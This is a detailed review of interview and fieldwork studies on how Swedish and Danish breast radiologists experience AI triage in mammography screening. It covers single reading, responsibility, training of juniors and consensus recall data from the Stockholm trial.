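The radiologists saw the AI result only in consensus discussions. If the 11 radiologists shared the work equally, each read about 10,100 exams without AI and took part in about 1,100 consensus discussions with the AI result on the screen (6,002 exams, with two radiologists for each). They therefore knew AI mostly from exams that AI or a colleague had flagged, and they discussed an AI-cleared exam only if a radiologist had flagged it. As a result, the seven had plenty of practice in judging AI flags but hardly any in relying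 on a low score.

Engström and Viberg Johansson sorted the answers into three themes: AI's contribution to health care, how the radiologists saw themselves and their profession when they used it, and AI as a tool among others. The radiologists were generally positive about AI's contribution. Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, later expressed the last view in almost the same words. The researchers suggest that breast radiology could be a starting point for AI elsewhere in health care. Seven people's comfort with one program is weak evidence for that, and the researchers recommend quantitative studies before anyone generalises.

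### Why wrong results did not trouble them

According to Klingvall and Fernow, the radiologists said that the AI sometimes gave ambiguous or incorrect results, which added to their work. A typical example would be a score slightly above the threshold, with an outline around something that looks harmless. Yet Engström and Viberg Johansson found that the radiologists felt comfortable handling such results.

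The seven radiologists were comfortable with AI errors, probably partly because the trial's design meant these errors could do little harm. When AI flagged a healthy woman's exam, two radiologists could dismiss the flag after a short discussion. When AI gave a low score to an exam with cancer, the score had no effect, because two radiologists read the exam anyway. The radiologists could also dismiss a correct flag, but if only the AI had flagged the exam, the woman was no worse off than under ordinary double reading, where nobody would have discussed her exam. The radiologists might not feel the same way where a low score removes one of the readers.

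The errors also help explain why the radiologists did not think AI would undermine their profession. Klingvall and Fernow report that they saw the program as a complement rather than an independent tool that could replace them, because its output was sometimes ambiguous or wrong and needed extra work. This is a reasonable view of the program they used, but as a reason to feel secure, it depends on the program's faults. A stronger reason is that screen reading is a small part of the job, at least in Norway, so radiologists could lose half of it and still have most of their work.

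### Confirmation or discovery

The interviewed radiologists valued AI as a backup and as a way to confirm their decisions. They did not see it as a method for correcting errors or discovering new things. (Klingvall and Fernow call it a "safety net", but the Stockholm program had no alert of the kind that PRAIM used.)

The trial's results seem to contradict them. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist plus AI found 261. Any cancer that is in the second count and missing from the first is one that AI flagged after both radiologists had judged the exam normal. There must be at least

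261 − 250 = 11

of these, and there may be more, because the two radiologists also found some cancers that the other pair missed.

But 11 cancers are few when 11 radiologists share the work. Two radiologists discuss each exam, so on average each would have taken part in two such discussions during the trial, out of about 1,100. Even if the true number were twice as high, discoveries would have been rare among the many confirmations and false alarms. The radiologists also couldn't have known that they had discovered a cancer until the biopsy, long after the discussion.

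Dembrower, who was responsible for the trial at the hospital and had all of its results, describes AI differently. In an article by the hospital (Capio S:t Görans Sjukhus in Swedish), she says that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things. They do not know what they miss, and she thinks AI complements them there. Her account fits the trial's figures better, although the interviews are a better guide to what using the program was like day to day.

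### What they meant by a complementary reader

The seven radiologists preferred AI as a complementary reader rather than an independent one. If "independent" means that AI reads alone, nearly all of the radiologists in the Swedish questionnaire agreed with them. If it also covers AI replacing one of two radiologists, the seven were more cautious than many, since that was the most popular option in the survey by Högberg and colleagues.

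Klingvall and Fernow's wording, an independent tool "that could replace them", fits the wider meaning better. The Stockholm radiologists may have preferred an additional reader because they were used to that arrangement, or because they had seen the program make mistakes when they worked with it. The hospital later replaced one of the two radiologists with AI instead.

None of the study's three themes is about recall, consensus or missed cancers, although the radiologists encountered the AI during consensus. Their comfort with its output does not show how much weight they gave it against a colleague's opinion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's records suggest they treated the two differently.

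### Danish radiologists before AI arrived

*Pieces of an AI*, a talk by Dorthe Brogård Kristensen at the University of Southern Denmark, describes a year of interviews with managers and radiologists at four Danish hospitals that were introducing AI. Kristensen is a professor at the university and studies digital health and algorithms. Her 2025 blog post, *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, describes the concerns in more detail. Several Danish regions were due to introduce AI that year, following the capital region.

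Some of the radiologists knew her from earlier projects and had approached her because they felt a pressing need to talk about their worries. Colleagues who were looking forward to AI had less reason to get in touch, so the radiologists she interviewed may have been more worried than their departments as a whole. She does not say how many people she interviewed and quotes none of the radiologists directly. No journal article based on the interviews seems to have appeared.

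Kristensen reports that the radiologists were very optimistic that AI could save time and raise the quality of screening. They cared most about how it would change their workflow and, through that, patient care. They also knew that AI makes mistakes and considered it crucial to be able to recognise them.

Several doctors objected that there were no figures on mortality. A chief physician told Kristensen that fewer deaths from breast cancer are the only result that matters clinically. That standard is hard to meet, because showing that a change in screening saves lives takes many years and very large groups of women. When Kristensen wrote, even the MASAI trial's results on interval cancers had not been published. They have since come out and were favorable, which answers part of the objection, but fewer interval cancers do not prove that fewer women die.

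The blog post's list of typical AI errors comes from observation, not from the interviews. Kristensen and her colleague Perle Møhl followed the work in a unit in the capital region and noted that the software marked surgical scars, implants, calcifications, blood vessels and lymph nodes as suspicious.

### From decision-maker to quality controller

Kristensen argues that radiologists go from making the decision to supervising the AI and controlling the quality of its work. She presents this as her own analysis, and nothing suggests that the radiologists called themselves "quality controllers".

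Formally, a radiologist in the Danish capital region still decides on every exam. Dembrower says much the same of her department in Stockholm, where one radiologist now works with AI. Nicholls quotes her as saying, "In this case, the radiologist is the lead and the decision maker."

Calling an exam normal still requires two readers to agree, although in the capital region the AI is now one of the two for low-scored exams.

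AI has changed how much the radiologist knows before reading an exam. In ordinary double reading, each radiologist has to work out from scratch whether the exam is normal. A Danish radiologist who opens an exam with a low score can already see that AI has rated it normal. It is then easy to answer the narrower question of whether there is any reason to disagree. Kristensen's term is a good description of this way of working. It fits less well where the AI result stays hidden until consensus, as in the first of the two Norwegian sub-studies, because a radiologist there has no AI result to check while reading.

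Checking AI also involves looking for missed cancers when the score is low and deciding whether the marked areas deserve attention when it is high. Kristensen's examples of harm mostly concern high scores: unnecessary recalls, overtreatment and, at worst, unnecessary surgery. She also mentions overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. In the capital region, no one has to catch these errors alone, because radiologists read alone only when the score is low, where the danger is a missed cancer.

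Overdiagnosis is also a poor test of quality control. An experienced radiologist can dismiss a mark on a harmless blood vessel, but no one, even with a second radiologist's help, can reliably tell from a mammogram whether a real cancer would ever have become dangerous.

### No guidelines and no training

According to Kristensen, radiologists have no general guidelines for controlling the quality of AI and haven't been trained to do it. She states this as a fact and doesn't attribute it to the people she interviewed. The Danish capital region has a procedure that sets how many radiologists read an exam and what happens when they disagree with AI, but Kristensen's point is about how radiologists read the exam and decide whether to disagree. For example, a radiologist may know that she is the only human reader of an exam and still have no guidance on whether to read it differently from other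 exams, or on how certain she should be before she overrules a low score.

She also asks how much time AI will save if radiologists have to check it carefully. The question is fair, but checking a low-scored exam properly means reading it, and the calculations of saved time already include that reading. Any extra time would go into studying the AI's marks and working out why they are wrong.

Her question about younger colleagues is harder to answer because they are supposed to learn to correct the AI while reading fewer exams than their seniors did.

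### A burden for one instead of two

Near the end of the blog post, Kristensen writes that AI might leave individual radiologists with a significant burden that two people used to share. She says this in her own voice. The radiologists may well have said it first, since she writes that she is sharing their concerns, but she does not separate their words from hers.

She asks who is responsible if both the AI and the radiologist make a mistake, which is at least partly a question of legal liability. The burden she mentions is the radiologist's own sense of being answerable for a decision. Even if a hospital accepted all the liability, a radiologist could still worry about an exam that she alone had called normal.

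The capital region's first year with AI gives an idea of how often this situation arises. Healthcare in Europe's *Impact on mammography performance* puts the number of radiologists who did the single readings at 19. If they shared the 38,977 single-read exams equally, each was the only human reader of

38,977 ÷ 19 ≈ 2,050

exams in a year, or about 40 a week. The great majority of these women had no cancer. The burden is that one of them might, and that no colleague will look at her exam unless the radiologist flags it.

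### What the Stockholm staff feared before losing a reader

If the workflow explains why the Danish radiologists were more worried, the Stockholm radiologists should have become more worried when their hospital decided that one radiologist, rather than two, would read each exam with AI. In *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) describe how the hospital's staff prepared for this change, which took effect in June 2023.

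Ten staff members took part, including three breast radiologists, who met as a group for half an hour. Two engineering students led the sessions. They asked each group's members to write down their thoughts before the discussion so that nobody would just follow the others. The prompts included "What could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist?" The students also interviewed two outside experts. The sessions and interviews produced 87 risks, which the researchers reduced to 23 by removing repeats and less relevant ones.

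One of the 23 risks was greater pressure on the single reader, who would know that no other radiologist could catch a mistake by the AI. Kristensen describes almost the same burden at a hospital where radiologists had recently said they were comfortable with AI. Nearly all participants also asked who would be responsible for mistakes once AI had replaced a radiologist. The study lists the pressure as a risk to staff and the allocation of responsibility as a legal risk.

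In the interview study, radiologists and radiographers both named a further risk, which was that a radiologist might miss a note about a woman's symptoms. Radiographers write down symptoms that a woman mentions during the exam, such as a lump she has felt, and these may not show in the images. If an AI system that reads only images replaces one of the two radiologists, just one person is left to notice the note. The hospital therefore had radiographers mark these exams electronically so that they go to a special list.

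Participants also feared that radiologists would rely too much on AI and that junior radiologists would not become as skilled as their seniors. To make up for the lack of practice, they suggested shadow assessments, in which juniors read exams for training.

The hospital's plans also describe some of what quality control would involve. Staff would regularly check whether the distribution of AI scores had changed, both overall and among exams that radiologists had flagged, exams that led to recall and exams of women who turned out to have cancer. These statistics are needed because a radiologist who reads one exam at a time can correct a single error but would hardly notice that a software update had lowered all the scores slightly. Gerigoorian and colleagues also recommend checking whether individual radiologists tend to agree with the AI, so quality control would cover radiologists too.

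The planners proposed holding regular workplace meetings and sharing evidence that the AI performed well, to relieve the pressure on single readers. These measures might make a radiologist less afraid of missing a cancer, but they do not give her a colleague to share the decision with. The study did not test whether any of the measures worked.

### The hospital after the change

For what happened next, the best available account is Dembrower's, which Nicholls reports from a meeting of the European Society of Breast Imaging. Some colleagues were sceptical at first, she said. Before the change, radiologists had worked evenings and weekends to clear the backlog. Afterwards the queues disappeared along with the extra shifts, and radiologists could spend more time on women with a diagnosis. Recall fell by 26%, and the number of cancers found in screening rose by 12.2%. (She also gave a 13% fall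 in false positives. That figure must measure something else, because if recall falls by 26% while more of the recalled women have cancer, false alarms must fall by more than 26%.)

Her department invites 80,000 women a year, and 75 to 80% attend, which makes 60,000 to 64,000 exams, each read by one person before any consensus discussion. If the department still has 11 radiologists, each reads about 5,500 to 5,800 exams a year without a second radiologist. At that rate, these radiologists, who once seemed very calm about AI, do well over twice as much single reading as those in the Danish capital region did in their first year with it.

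Dembrower is well placed to describe the change, but she also led it and speaks as head of the department. Shorter working hours could make radiologists happier with AI even if each normal verdict weighs on them more than before.

### Workflow, experience or interviewer

The risk sessions make it possible to compare two groups at the same hospital, in addition to comparing Sweden with Denmark.

| | Stockholm interviews | Stockholm risk sessions | Danish interviews |
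|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of AI in screening | About a year | Probably one to two years for the radiologists | Before its introduction |
| Human readers of each exam | Two, with AI as a third reader | One, in the planned workflow | One instead of two for at least some exams, in the expected workflow |
| Subject of the questions | Experience with AI | What could go wrong | Views of AI before its introduction |
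| Who asked | Researchers, one of whom had worked with the trial's leaders | Two engineering students, who wrote the study with the trial's leaders | A professor whom worried radiologists had approached |
| Burden on a single reader | Not among the main findings | Among the 23 risks | Raised by Kristensen in her own voice |

Experience seems to reduce some worries but not all. Gerigoorian and colleagues report that staff became more accepting of AI as they used it and saw its benefits, which agrees with Dembrower's memory of early scepticism. But the three radiologists in the risk sessions were accustomed to AI as a third reader, at a hospital that had used AI since 2021, and the list of risks still included the pressure on a single reader. The University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists* reports that some very experienced radiologists in a Danish unit that already had AI found its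 marks distracting.

The interviewers probably influenced the findings too. Viberg Johansson wrote her study of screened women with Dembrower, the radiologists' own head physician. In a department of about 11 radiologists, it would have been easy to guess who had said what, so some may have softened their criticism. In Denmark, selection favored critical views because worried radiologists sought Kristensen out. Her talk also starts from the idea that AI is never a simple fix for a staff shortage, which may have made her focus more on problems than on benefits.

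The risk sessions were also biased toward finding problems, because participants were asked what could go wrong. The finding about single readers is still hard to dismiss. Dembrower and Fredrik Strand, whom Capio S:t Görans Sjukhus names as the trial's principal investigator, co-wrote the study and had good reason to want the change to succeed, but they singled out the pressure on the single reader as a risk that needs further investigation.

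The workflow therefore explains this worry better than experience or the interviewer does. Radiologists in two countries raised it with different researchers when a hospital was about to remove a human reader, but it was not a main finding where two radiologists still read every exam. The other Danish concerns, about mortality and training, have less to do with the number of readers, and some may fade with experience or better evidence.

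However, neither of the worried groups had yet tried the workflow they were talking about, and reading alone may turn out to be less stressful than they expected. The Stockholm radiologists could settle this because they have worked with AI both with and without a second human reader, but nobody seems to have published interviews with them since June 2023.

There also seem to be no interview studies with radiologists in the Norwegian or German screening programs. Germany would be especially useful for the comparison because radiologists in PRAIM could see that AI had tagged an exam as normal and knew that a colleague would read it too. Interviews with them could show whether the tag is enough to make a radiologist feel like a quality controller, or whether that feeling comes only when no colleague reads the exam.

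## Fieldwork in Danish breast radiology units

Radiologists in the Danish capital region had already tried reading alone, unlike the radiologists in Stockholm and in the Danish hospitals waiting for AI who worried about it. Perle Møhl, an anthropologist at the University of Southern Denmark, spent five months in one of the region's breast radiology units. Two other researchers, Astrid Galsgaard and Anders Buch, followed five breast radiologists at a hospital just north of Copenhagen. All three researchers could watch the radiologists work at the screen as well as hear what they said about it. Their observations date from about 2022 and 2023, when the radiologists were still getting used to the program.

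### Talking with radiologists while they read

Møhl (2026), in *At se kræft* ("Seeing cancer"), describes a unit that introduced AI in November 2021. She arrived about six months later, which would be around May 2022, when the region extended single reading to the whole low-risk group. A University of Southern Denmark project page on the same subject, *AI in breast cancer screening*, gives October 2022 as the start. On either date, the radiologists had worked with AI for less than a year when she arrived.

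As a sensory anthropologist, Møhl studies how people in a trade learn to see or feel things that outsiders miss. Such skills are hard to ask about in an interview. A radiologist may read several hundred exams in a day, and she has never had to put much of what she knows about normal breasts into words. Møhl therefore talked with radiologists as they worked, asking specific questions about the AI system and the judgments they were making. She calls these exchanges "explicitation conversations" because they bring out knowledge that people use without stating it. She also listened to remarks and outbursts in the screening room and to discussions of the AI when technicians came by, and she followed the training of future breast radiologists.

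While reading one day, an experienced radiologist who hardly knew Møhl exclaimed, unprompted, "Isn't it incredible how different breasts can be?!" For Møhl, the remark helped explain why the work is more than recognising the same pattern again and again. Cysts and certain cancers have typical appearances, but a radiologist has to interpret them against the layout of each particular breast.

Explaining their reading aloud probably slows radiologists down, and they may look harder at an AI mark because someone is asking about it. Møhl also finds the early phase interesting because tensions between people and a new system are most visible then, so she may have seen the friction at its worst. The journal published her article as a debate piece, in which she argues that programs that overlook radiologists' trained vision risk undermining the expertise screening depends on. She does not state how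 many radiologists she observed, so readers cannot tell what share of the staff she means by "some" or "several".

### Marks that some skipped and others checked

The radiologists called the AI system "Arthur", though nobody could really tell Møhl where the name came from. They knew the name made the program sound like a person. The system's marks appear most clearly on the last screen of the workflow. Some radiologists said they ignored the marks, and Møhl saw them skip that screen.

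Other radiologists, perhaps especially the most experienced, complained that the marks disturbed their concentration but still studied them. They spent extra time judging the program's suggestions and looked for patterns in what it missed or got wrong. They also began to question their own readings. They said this took effort and time, and that time was their scarcest resource.

One can work out how much extra time it would take to cancel the benefit of triage. In its first year with AI, the region saved 33.5% of its readings. If each remaining reading took longer by a fraction *x*, the radiologists would be back where they started when

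(1 − 0.335) × (1 + *x*) = 1, which gives *x* ≈ 0.50.

For slower reading to cancel the 33.5% saving, a reading that used to take 30 seconds would have to take 45. Møhl's account doesn't suggest that the whole staff slowed down that much, particularly since some of them skipped the marks. But even a 10% slowdown would reduce the saving to about 27%, and a count of readings would not show it. Møhl did not time the readings, so the real figure is unknown.

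### Learning when to overrule the AI

In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch studied two Danish hospitals. Radiologists used AI for breast screening at only one of them. At the other, radiographers used a program that grades osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. Across both hospitals, over 12 months in 2022 and 2023, the researchers shadowed staff 20 times, for two to three hours each, and held 24 interviews with 14 people.

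They do not name the breast screening hospital or its software, but the hospital lies just north of Copenhagen and had used AI in screening for about half a year when they observed the work. It is therefore quite likely the unit that Møhl studied at about the same time. If so, some of the same radiologists may have spoken to both them and Møhl, which would make agreement between the two studies weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different hospitals.

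Galsgaard and Buch gave the five breast radiologists Greek letters as names, and their reactions varied widely:

| Radiologist | Screening experience | Response to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eta | 8 years | Calls it a kind of colleague; rechecks its marks after a near miss |
| Theta | 9 years | Overrules low scores easily but finds middle scores hard to dismiss |
| Sigma | 10 years | Considers it a safer first reader than a junior radiologist |
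| Tau | Over 30 years | Often ignores it because it slows the work down |
| Kappa | Over 30 years | Calls the work a collaboration in which neither side is perfect alone |

Møhl suspected that the most experienced radiologists minded the marks most. Tau fits this pattern, but Kappa, who has worked in screening for as many years, does not.

Two of Eta's colleagues disregarded an AI mark and overlooked a cancer in a woman's right breast. The AI had marked the area as dense tissue. By luck, they noticed something else in the same breast and recalled her for that. Eta examined her and found a large tumour where the AI mark was. Since then, Eta has rechecked the program's marks and spent much more time on each exam. Tau, who often ignores the AI, reports no such experience.

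Theta, by contrast, described becoming more inclined to recall a woman when the AI gave her exam a middle-range score, even when Theta saw nothing wrong. Overruling a low score was easy when Theta saw something suspicious. The difference makes sense because wrongly overruling a low score puts the exam up for discussion, where colleagues can still decide against recall, while wrongly dismissing a higher score may send a woman home with a cancer that the AI had pointed to. Theta believed that this caution led to more recalls. Recall fell in the screening program as a whole, so either other changes outweighed the effect or few colleagues were as cautious.

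Theta also raised a problem with the worklist. Double reading depends on two independent opinions, but the AI-supported worklist shows the name of the first reader. If it is the AI, Theta knows that the exam has a low score. If it is a colleague, the score must be higher, and Theta reads more carefully. Before the AI was introduced, the first reader's name revealed nothing about the exam. With the AI cases, Theta reported "zooming in on NT-AI's markings, checking for errors there" (NT-AI is the researchers' abbreviation for AI with one narrow task). This account from daily work comes close to Kristensen's idea of the radiologist as a quality controller.

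Going from mark to mark is an awkward way to check an AI-cleared exam, because the radiologist could miss a cancer that the program did not mark.

The knee clinic is less relevant but shows the same difficulty more plainly. On the AI program's first day, a senior radiographer disagreed with its diagnosis, asked a radiologist to look at the images, and sent the patient for a further scan against the protocol. The managers considered having somebody verify each result, but realised this would use up the staff time the program was meant to save. The radiographers started checking the images anyway, and took strong disagreements to a senior radiographer or a radiologist. These radiographers had no training in diagnosis. Breast radiologists have the knowledge to overrule an AI system, but said they lacked clear instructions on working with it.

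Drawing on fieldwork at both hospitals, Galsgaard and Buch conclude that AI transforms professional expertise rather than simply diluting it, because staff learn when to trust, question or overrule the program. The five breast radiologists were trying to learn this, but they had made very different rules for themselves. The researchers did not compare the radiologists' habits with what happened to the women, so the study does not show whether the rules are good.

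### The errors they came to know

Møhl adds that the radiologists judged the marks knowing the program's typical mistakes, which they had learned through experience. It marked ordinary cysts as well as the calcifications and blood vessels that Kristensen lists.

Many of these errors come from overlapping structures. A mammogram is a flat picture, so structures at different depths in the breast overlap. A small cyst in front of a blood vessel and some connective tissue can look like a single solid mass. In the second view, taken from another angle, the same structures appear apart. Radiologists go back and forth between the views to build a three-dimensional picture in their minds. According to Møhl, the program analyzed each image by itself and could not compare the two views, or the left breast with the right.

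The program also had no earlier exams. Møhl often watched radiologists call up a woman's previous mammograms and scroll quickly back and forth through them, although the images differed in quality and angle. She compares the effect to a time-lapse film. Scrolling this way let them see whether a lump was growing or shrinking, or had been there for years. They could also look up previous operations and read the radiographer's notes about scars or moles, which the program did not consult.

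All the errors that Møhl lists are false alarms, because the screen shows what the AI marked but gives no sign of a cancer it missed. Radiologists who work with the AI every day therefore learn far more about the harmless things it marks than about the cancers it overlooks. Yet they need to know what it overlooks when they read an AI-cleared exam alone. In the lecture *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, the head of the screening program, Vejborg (2026), reported that by the end of 2022 radiologists had found 14 cancers among the low-scored exams, all of them new or changed since the woman's previous exam. This suggests that looking through old images is a better check on a low score than inspecting the marks.

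Nobody had formally recorded what the radiologists knew about these errors. Each had learned it separately, and a new colleague would presumably have to start again. A shared list might help, although a software update could make it out of date without anyone noticing. Møhl found that even though the radiologists knew about the errors, constantly comparing their own readings with the program's raised new doubts about both.

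### Alone with a normal exam

Under single reading, the radiologists felt responsible for a very large number of exams that AI had rated likely normal and that no colleague would read. Several told Møhl that being alone with this responsibility was new to them. She attributes this to how they were used to handling doubt. An unsure radiologist would go back to the image with a colleague, point to what was hard to read, and discuss it, and the two would share the decision. The program supplies a score, but it cannot give reasons, reconsider them in conversation, or share the responsibility in any way that would matter to the radiologist.

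This is puzzling at first, because the two readers in double reading do not confer either, and a single reader can still flag an exam for consensus. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* adds that the radiologists there can bring in a third experienced colleague. So any radiologist who flags an AI-cleared exam will have other radiologists involved in the decision.

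Single reading removes the second look that radiologists used to get without asking. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks it is almost certainly harmless. Under double reading, she could record the exam as normal, knowing that a colleague would also read it and might see it differently. Under single reading, she has to either call the exam normal on her own or take up her colleagues' time with a doubt that is probably groundless. Each radiologist does around 40 single readings a week on average, so she cannot flag every such exam without losing the time that single reading saves. The loneliness that Møhl describes would then come mostly from small doubts that radiologists decide not to flag.

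Two of the radiologists whom Galsgaard and Buch followed seem to contradict this. Eta said that the AI score gave "a sense of being three, and not just two, reading the images". But there are three readers only when two radiologists read the exam, so Eta must have been thinking of exams with higher scores. On an AI-cleared exam, the two readers would be Eta and the program.

Sigma's view is harder to reconcile with Møhl's. Sigma felt reassured on seeing the AI listed as first reader, and considered it "much safer than the junior radiologist readers". Before AI, the other reader might have been a trainee, and a radiologist who doubted the trainee's judgment would have found little relief in a second reading. For such a radiologist, single reading may feel less solitary than the old arrangement did. Møhl does not report anybody who felt this way, though her "several" does not rule out colleagues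 who did. Galsgaard and Buch did not ask how common Sigma's view was either.

None of the five knew what would happen if they and the AI both missed a cancer. The head of their department had no doubts about who was responsible: "It is always the doctor's and the doctor's alone". This rule is clear, and it probably makes the responsibility feel heavier, since radiologists cannot share any of it with the program. Eta supposed that radiologists and AI would one day share responsibility, but could not imagine how. Tau feared that the program might eventually be given authority to approve or reject a radiologist's reading, making the radiologist a "machinist" who is responsible for decisions she no longer makes.

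### Responsibility toward women who return

Radiologists felt a strong responsibility in breast screening before AI was introduced. Møhl's main example is "Karen", who has more than 30 years' experience. When Karen flags something suspicious, she remembers the images vividly. When the woman comes in for further examination, Karen examines the breast by hand and matches what she feels with the images she remembers. She attributes this memory to a constant sense of responsibility for the women's lives and health.

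An earlier blog post by Møhl, published by the University of Helsinki, describes "Hanne", a semi-retired radiologist with over 25 years in the field, who does the same thing as Karen and explains it in the same way. Karen and Hanne may well be one person under two pseudonyms, so it is safer to count them as one source.

*The expert eye* (2025) describes this side of the work in more detail, though its research question does not mention AI. It reports 12 weeks of fieldwork at a breast radiology department, where the researchers observed how radiologists deal with unclear findings in women called back for more tests after screening. *Communicating the risk of recall in mammography screening*, a related paper on radiographers by Gram, Jønsson and colleagues, also reports 12 weeks of fieldwork, spread over a year at a Danish screening unit and its assessment clinic. It probably draws on the same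 visits.

The radiologists in the clinic expressed a strong sense of ethical obligation, which the researchers trace to what the screening program expects of them. This made them cautious, which in a clinic means more tests. But they also knew that more testing brings a risk of overdiagnosis, since nobody can predict how an ambiguous finding will develop. Experienced radiologists drew on their knowledge, what they saw and felt, and their emotions to decide when they could safely do less. The researchers call this ability the "expert eye".

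A strong feeling of responsibility among radiologists in an AI-supported unit therefore does not prove that AI caused it. Møhl's radiologists would presumably have felt much of it anyway, but they singled out being alone with it as new.

Radiologists also have more ways to resolve doubt in the clinic than in the reading room. A radiologist who is unsure about a recalled woman can do an ultrasound or take a biopsy, and she will often know the answer within days. When she is unsure about an AI-cleared exam, she has only the images. If she calls the exam normal, she hears nothing more about it unless she was wrong, in which case she may learn of an interval cancer a year or more later. Karen remembers exams she has flagged, and she may meet those women, but Møhl describes no comparable memory of the thousands of normal exams.

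If responsibility usually makes radiologists more cautious, single readers might flag more and more exams to be on the safe side. Theta's reaction to middle scores is a small example of such caution, though two radiologists read those exams. According to *The expert eye*, resisting this tendency takes experience, so it matters how future radiologists will gain that experience.

### What trainees no longer read

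Doctors training as breast radiologists in the unit may read screening exams only as one of two readers. This safety rule made little difference while every exam had two human readers. Now that triage assigns only one reader to low-scored exams, trainees read only exams with medium or high scores, alongside an experienced colleague.

Senior radiologists told Møhl that this worried them because they considered the many uninteresting exams essential training, as did the Swedish respondent who wrote of the normal breast as background. Books are of limited help. The trainees also watched a large collection of online lectures by the radiologist László Tabár, who comments on mammograms, draws coloured marks on them and occasionally shows pictures of flowers and trees. Møhl takes this as a sign of how hard it is to turn such skill into rules.

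The loss is real, but one should not exaggerate it. Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, about a third of the exams in the region had two human readers, and 6.65% of these led to recall. The other 93% or so did not. Trainees therefore still see mostly healthy breasts, as Møhl points out in the blog post. What they miss is the plainest exams. The exams they do read are also an unusual selection, since recall was

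6.65 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 2.7

times as common among them as in the screened population as a whole. A doctor who learns on this selection may come to expect cancer more often than it occurs, and could turn into a reader who flags too much. She might also be slow to see how subtle a cancer can look in a breast that seems entirely ordinary.

A year into Galsgaard and Buch's study, the head of the department said that junior radiologists were losing training because the AI handled most of the exams. The department responded by limiting the AI's role as first reader to low-scored exams, so that trainees could practise on the more complex ones. The head had initially expected the AI to become first reader of higher-scored exams too, so this probably meant giving up that plan. The radiologists who spoke to Møhl were concerned about the easy exams instead.

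Under this rule, a radiologist who has trained since November 2021 will first read AI-cleared exams in regular screening on the day she is allowed to read alone, an odd consequence that neither study spells out. She will then be reading the exams she has practised least without a colleague. The shadow assessments that the Stockholm staff proposed would be one way to avoid this, because a trainee could read low-scored exams without her verdict counting. She could also practise on old exams from before triage. Either option would take some of the trainee's time, and some of a senior radiologist's if someone is to comment on her readings.

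So far this is a concern senior radiologists have about their successors. Møhl followed trainees at work but does not report their opinion of the change, and nobody in these studies tested whether current trainees read less accurately than earlier ones did. Møhl expects the effects to take a long time to appear. She also worries, more speculatively, that fewer doctors may choose the specialty if they keep hearing that AI will replace radiologists.

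Training also matters by the program's own standards. Three years before AI arrived, Ilse Vejborg listed training, audits and readers who interpret many exams among the things vital to good screening, in an interview with AuntMinnie (*How Denmark strives for quality in breast screening*, 2018).

### The program head's account

Vejborg's lecture of February 2026 is the most recent description of the Danish routine by someone who runs it. She explains that the main aim of introducing AI was to reduce the radiologists' workload while keeping the quality of screening stable. Buying the system and putting it into use took about three months of close cooperation between the region's technical staff, the suppliers and the clinical staff. She considers AI a valuable tool for sorting exams by risk. Her slides cover the saved readings and the program's results at length, but not how the radiologists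 found the work, whether single reading is a burden to them, or what trainees now see.

Little in Vejborg's account thus contradicts Møhl's directly, but the two give different weight to the same facts. Vejborg sees it as a safeguard that a radiologist always has the last word. The radiologists who talked to Møhl agreed that they had the last word, and they found this lonely. Vejborg also measures workload by the number of readings, while some of the radiologists complained that their remaining readings took more effort. Both can be right, as the calculation above shows.

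The good early results in her lecture do not show whether the radiologists' worries were justified either. Andreas Lauritzen, who led the first analysis of the Danish figures with Vejborg's group, told RSNA that results depend partly on the radiologists and on how they interact with the AI system. The radiologists doing the single readings in 2022 had all learned to read mammograms before AI. If the program did well because they checked the low-scored exams thoroughly, colleagues who trained differently, or who have seen several more years of reassuring scores, may not be as thorough.

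The program Møhl saw at work may no longer be the one in use. Vejborg's early simulations used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and by 2026 the region had moved to version 2.1.0-B. Møhl wrote in her blog post that earlier images were missing from the analysis "at least in the current set-up". She adds in the article that Lauritzen's group suggested improving the program by having it use earlier exams, compare the two views and assess symmetry between the breasts. A version that did this would probably make fewer of the mistakes the radiologists had learned to recognise, and it might catch some of the changes over time that previously only they could see.

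Vejborg's slides still state that AI has no previous exams to compare with, but the statement accompanies results from 2021 and 2022, so it may describe the older version. If the newer version compares exams over time, radiologists have lost part of their advantage over it in the low-scored exams and need to revise what they have informally learned about its errors. They would still have nobody to ask about a faint shadow unless they flagged the exam.

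## Consensus decisions recorded in the Stockholm trial

The Stockholm hospital's records allow a partial comparison between radiologists' habits of overruling AI and what happened to the women, which nobody made for the Danish radiologists. During the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the hospital recorded who or what had flagged each exam, whether the consensus discussion led to recall, and whether the woman turned out to have cancer. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, March 2025) uses these records to compare what happened after human flags and after AI flags.

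In consensus discussions, radiologists recalled women flagged only by AI about a third as often as women flagged only by a colleague. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was far more common in those flagged only by AI. The researchers suspect that the radiologists gave AI too little weight. That may be right, but nobody has yet reported how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer.

### Recall by who flagged the exam

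The two radiologists in a consensus discussion could see the AI result for every exam, including those that only a colleague had flagged. They also had the woman's medical history. A workshop before the trial covered the AI scores and markings, and Karin Dembrower, one of the 11 radiologists, then trained her colleagues on the job.

The trial protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), differs from the published paper on one point. In the protocol, the second radiologist looks at the AI result after recording a verdict, whereas in the paper neither radiologist sees it. In both versions, the radiologists record their own verdicts first, so human flags can be separated from AI flags in the analysis.

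The 2025 analysis covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the main analysis. The hospital had recalled more than 360 of the 590 women left out, so many of them probably had symptoms, such as a lump, that called for an examination regardless of the images.

The table shows the results, including the positive predictive value, which is the share of recalled women who had cancer. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published counts with Wilson's method, show how much chance could have affected each percentage.

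| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Women recalled | Share recalled (95% interval) | Cancers | Positive predictive value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 | 4.6% (3.7–5.6) | 19 | 22% (15–32) |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 14.2% (12.6–15.8) | 9 | 3.4% (1.8–6.4) |
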